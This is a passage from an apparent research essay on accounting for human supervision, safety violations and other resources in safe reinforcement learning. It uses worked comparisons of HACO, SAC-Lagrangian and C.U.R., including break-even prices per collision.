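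| Robot | C.U.R.: violations after training | C.U.R.: with recorded violations added | Fleet-EnsembleDAgger: violations after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 289 | 665 | 570 |
| Four-legged | 64 | 127 | 109 |
| Hand | 2,344 | 2,391 | 1,765 |

Adding the recorded violations reverses the ranking for both walking robots. C.U.R. also had fewer violations with these robots during training, so a total over all phases might still favor it. The 376 violations happen only once, so they matter less the longer the robots stay in use.

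### What a full account contains

No published proposal includes every item that has turned out to matter. The supervision account below combines these proposals with items that earlier experiments were found to omit. Its last two columns describe HACO and SAC-Lagrangian in MetaDrive.

| Line | What to record | HACO | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Each assumption, its accuracy and the work needed to obtain it | A person who can already drive | A reward function and a collision detector |
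| Offline data | Recorded steps and the violations in them | None | None |
| Human time | Preparing, watching and controlling | 50 minutes, including 14 in control; preparation unknown | None during training; preparation unknown |
| Queries and takeovers | Number and length | 8,316 takeover steps | None |
| Steps by all agents trained | Includes teachers, earlier students and starting policies | 30,000 per run | 1 million per run |
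| Tuning | Runs, steps, human time and violations | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training horizon | Counted steps and number of repeated runs | 30,000 steps, 3 runs | 1 million steps, 5 runs |
| Violations by phase | Before, during and after training, and in tests | 30 in training, 0.79 per test episode | 1,840 in training, 0.72 per test episode |

Some lines overlap, so adding them together would count some help twice. For example, takeover steps are part of human time, and the counted steps are part of the steps by all agents.

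The true value of an unknown entry may be above zero. Li and colleagues tested each agent without a driver after every training iteration, so the two experiments caused more collisions than the 30 and 1,840 in training. They also say they developed HACO's design through prototyping, which probably took additional human time.

If several projects share the same help, the account should report the total resources it required and the number of uses separately. If a paper reports only the resources a teacher required per student, readers can't tell how many students the teacher is expected to train.

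### Dominance, matched budgets and prices

The safest way to compare two accounts is to check for dominance. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every line of the account and better on at least one, and its final policy is no worse. The conclusion holds however much someone values each line. H-DSAC appears to dominate PVP because it had fewer takeover steps and collisions, the same number of steps and a slightly higher success rate, although the differences could be due to chance.

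Dominance becomes rarer as an account gets longer. If two methods are equally likely to be better on each of $k$ independent lines, the chance that one dominates the other is $2^{1-k}$, which is 25% for three lines and less than 1% for eight. Neither HACO nor SAC-Lagrangian dominates the other, because HACO has fewer violations and takes fewer steps, but SAC-Lagrangian needs no driver.

A second approach is to match budgets by giving both methods the same amount of one resource and comparing the results. Hoque and colleagues did this for human time. One of their baselines learns only from recorded demonstrations, so they gave it extra demonstrations equal to the average amount of help that C.U.R. received. They also adjusted a baseline that assigns people at random so that it would use about as much human time as C.U.R.

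Methods matched on one line can still differ on the others, as the violations in C.U.R.'s recordings show. The result also holds only for the chosen budget. On EARL's peg task, the standard algorithm would look perfect in a test with frequent resets and useless in one with rare resets. Researchers should therefore try several budgets and plot the results.

Researchers can also compare methods at an equal number of violations. They could train each method until its 30th collision, then compare success rates. At its average collision rate, SAC-Lagrangian would reach that limit after about 16,000 of its million steps, probably long before it could drive. This would be a good test for a machine that can survive only a few accidents.

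The third approach is to use prices. If $x_i$ is the amount on line $i$ and $p_i$ the price of one unit, the total cost is

$$\sum_i p_i x_i .$$

The lines of the account must not overlap, so human time, for instance, should be counted only once. Sample code in Bista's textbook uses such weights to choose between trained policies. It subtracts from the reward 10 points per unit of cost above the limit, 5 times the violation rate, and 0.1 points per millisecond of excess delay. Changing these weights may change which policy is chosen.

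### What is 50 minutes of a driver's time worth?

Prices can settle the comparison between HACO and SAC-Lagrangian. HACO needs 50 minutes of a driver's time and has 1,810 fewer violations. Leaving the other lines aside for now, the driver is worth paying for if one avoided violation is worth more than

$$p^*=\frac{50\text{ minutes}}{1{,}840-30}\approx1.7\text{ seconds}$$

of the driver's time. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the driver costs $25 and the break-even price is 1.4 cents per violation.

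Several of these inputs are uncertain. In the robot experiments described earlier, total working time was about three times the recorded time. An employer might also pay for the three hours of rest after each session. SAC-Lagrangian's total depends on when its training stops. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Human time | Violations avoided | Break-even time per violation | Break-even price at $30 an hour |
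|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | 50 minutes | 1,810 | 1.7 seconds | 1.4 cents |
| Preparation triples the working time | 150 minutes | 1,810 | 5.0 seconds | 4.1 cents |
| The driver's rest is paid | 230 minutes | 1,810 | 7.6 seconds | 6.4 cents |
| SAC-Lagrangian stops after 100,000 steps | 50 minutes | 154 | 19 seconds | 16 cents |

The last row assumes that SAC-Lagrangian has violations at its average rate throughout training. It also makes SAC-Lagrangian look better than it should, because an agent that stopped training so early would probably drive worse than the one in the published results.

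A collision in a simulator damages nothing, so its price is close to zero and even 1.4 cents is too much. The remaining cost is mostly computing time. If a million steps took ten hours on a computer that costs 50 cents an hour, training SAC-Lagrangian would cost $5, compared with $25 for HACO's driver. Someone who only needs an agent for a driving game should choose SAC-Lagrangian, unless HACO's higher success rate (0.83 against 0.73) is worth the extra $20. But if the simulated collisions stand for real ones, they should be priced the same.

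Suppose an average collision with a real car costs $1,000, which is a low figure if any collisions injure people. HACO's 1,810 fewer collisions would then save $1.81 million for $25 in wages. The assumptions in the table make no practical difference, because the highest break-even price is only 16 cents.

Using a real car would also change the amount of human time needed. Li and colleagues recorded about 36,000 steps in an hour of driving, so SAC-Lagrangian's million steps would take about 28 hours. If a person had to sit in the car throughout, SAC-Lagrangian would need more human time than HACO and have more collisions, so HACO would be better whatever prices were put on the two. The person in the car would surely prevent some of SAC-Lagrangian's collisions, but SAC-Lagrangian would then no longer be learning without human help.

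HACO would still be too dangerous. Its 30 collisions would cost $30,000, over a thousand times the driver's wages. At these prices, it would be worth adding up to 33 hours of human work to prevent a single collision, for example by training the driver, lowering the car's speed or letting the agent practice in a simulator first. Comparing HACO only with SAC-Lagrangian would miss these better options.

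### Objections

Prior knowledge, the first line of the account, has no natural unit, so researchers can't say whether a drone's equations of motion help more than a safe fallback controller. They can still compare two methods if one requires everything the other does and more. For example, a filter that needs a model and a fallback controller uses more prior knowledge than one that needs only that model.

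Researchers can also measure how much the knowledge contributes by removing it or making it less accurate. For example, Gronauer and colleagues found that approximate equations reduced violations roughly tenfold, but that result applies to one method on a particular set of tasks. The same equations might add little for an agent that already has a good safety critic.

Prices also depend on the place and the purpose. A driver's wage differs between countries, and a dented bumper costs more on an expensive car. Researchers should therefore publish the quantities and let readers apply their own prices. They can also report a break-even price, as in the example, so that readers only need to know whether their own price is higher or lower.

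Some harms should not have a price, since few people would accept a death in exchange for any number of saved working hours. For such harms, the account can begin with a limit. A buyer first rules out every method that exceeds the limit and then uses prices to choose among the rest, much as a CMDP maximizes reward only among policies that meet the cost limit.

Full accounts take work, which is the strongest practical objection to them, but much of the information already exists. Training software usually records steps and violations, and a supervisor can write down when a session starts and ends. A few details in an appendix can be enough to reconstruct much of the rest, as with CISR's teacher. Counting also takes far less effort than the hundreds of runs that Jordan and colleagues consider necessary for a reliable ranking, so a laboratory that can do only three runs can still report everything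 they consumed.

The larger drawback may be that full reporting makes a team's results look worse. A team that reports 20,000 violations in its recorded data compares poorly with a team that doesn't report its own, even if the second team had more. Reviewers can reduce this disadvantage by treating a missing number as unknown rather than zero and asking for at least an estimate. A limit on a single line of the account can also encourage teams to move help to other lines. If only takeover steps count, for instance, a team can have its driver record demonstrations before training starts. A complete account makes this harder, because it lists the driver's hours under human time and the recorded steps under offline data.
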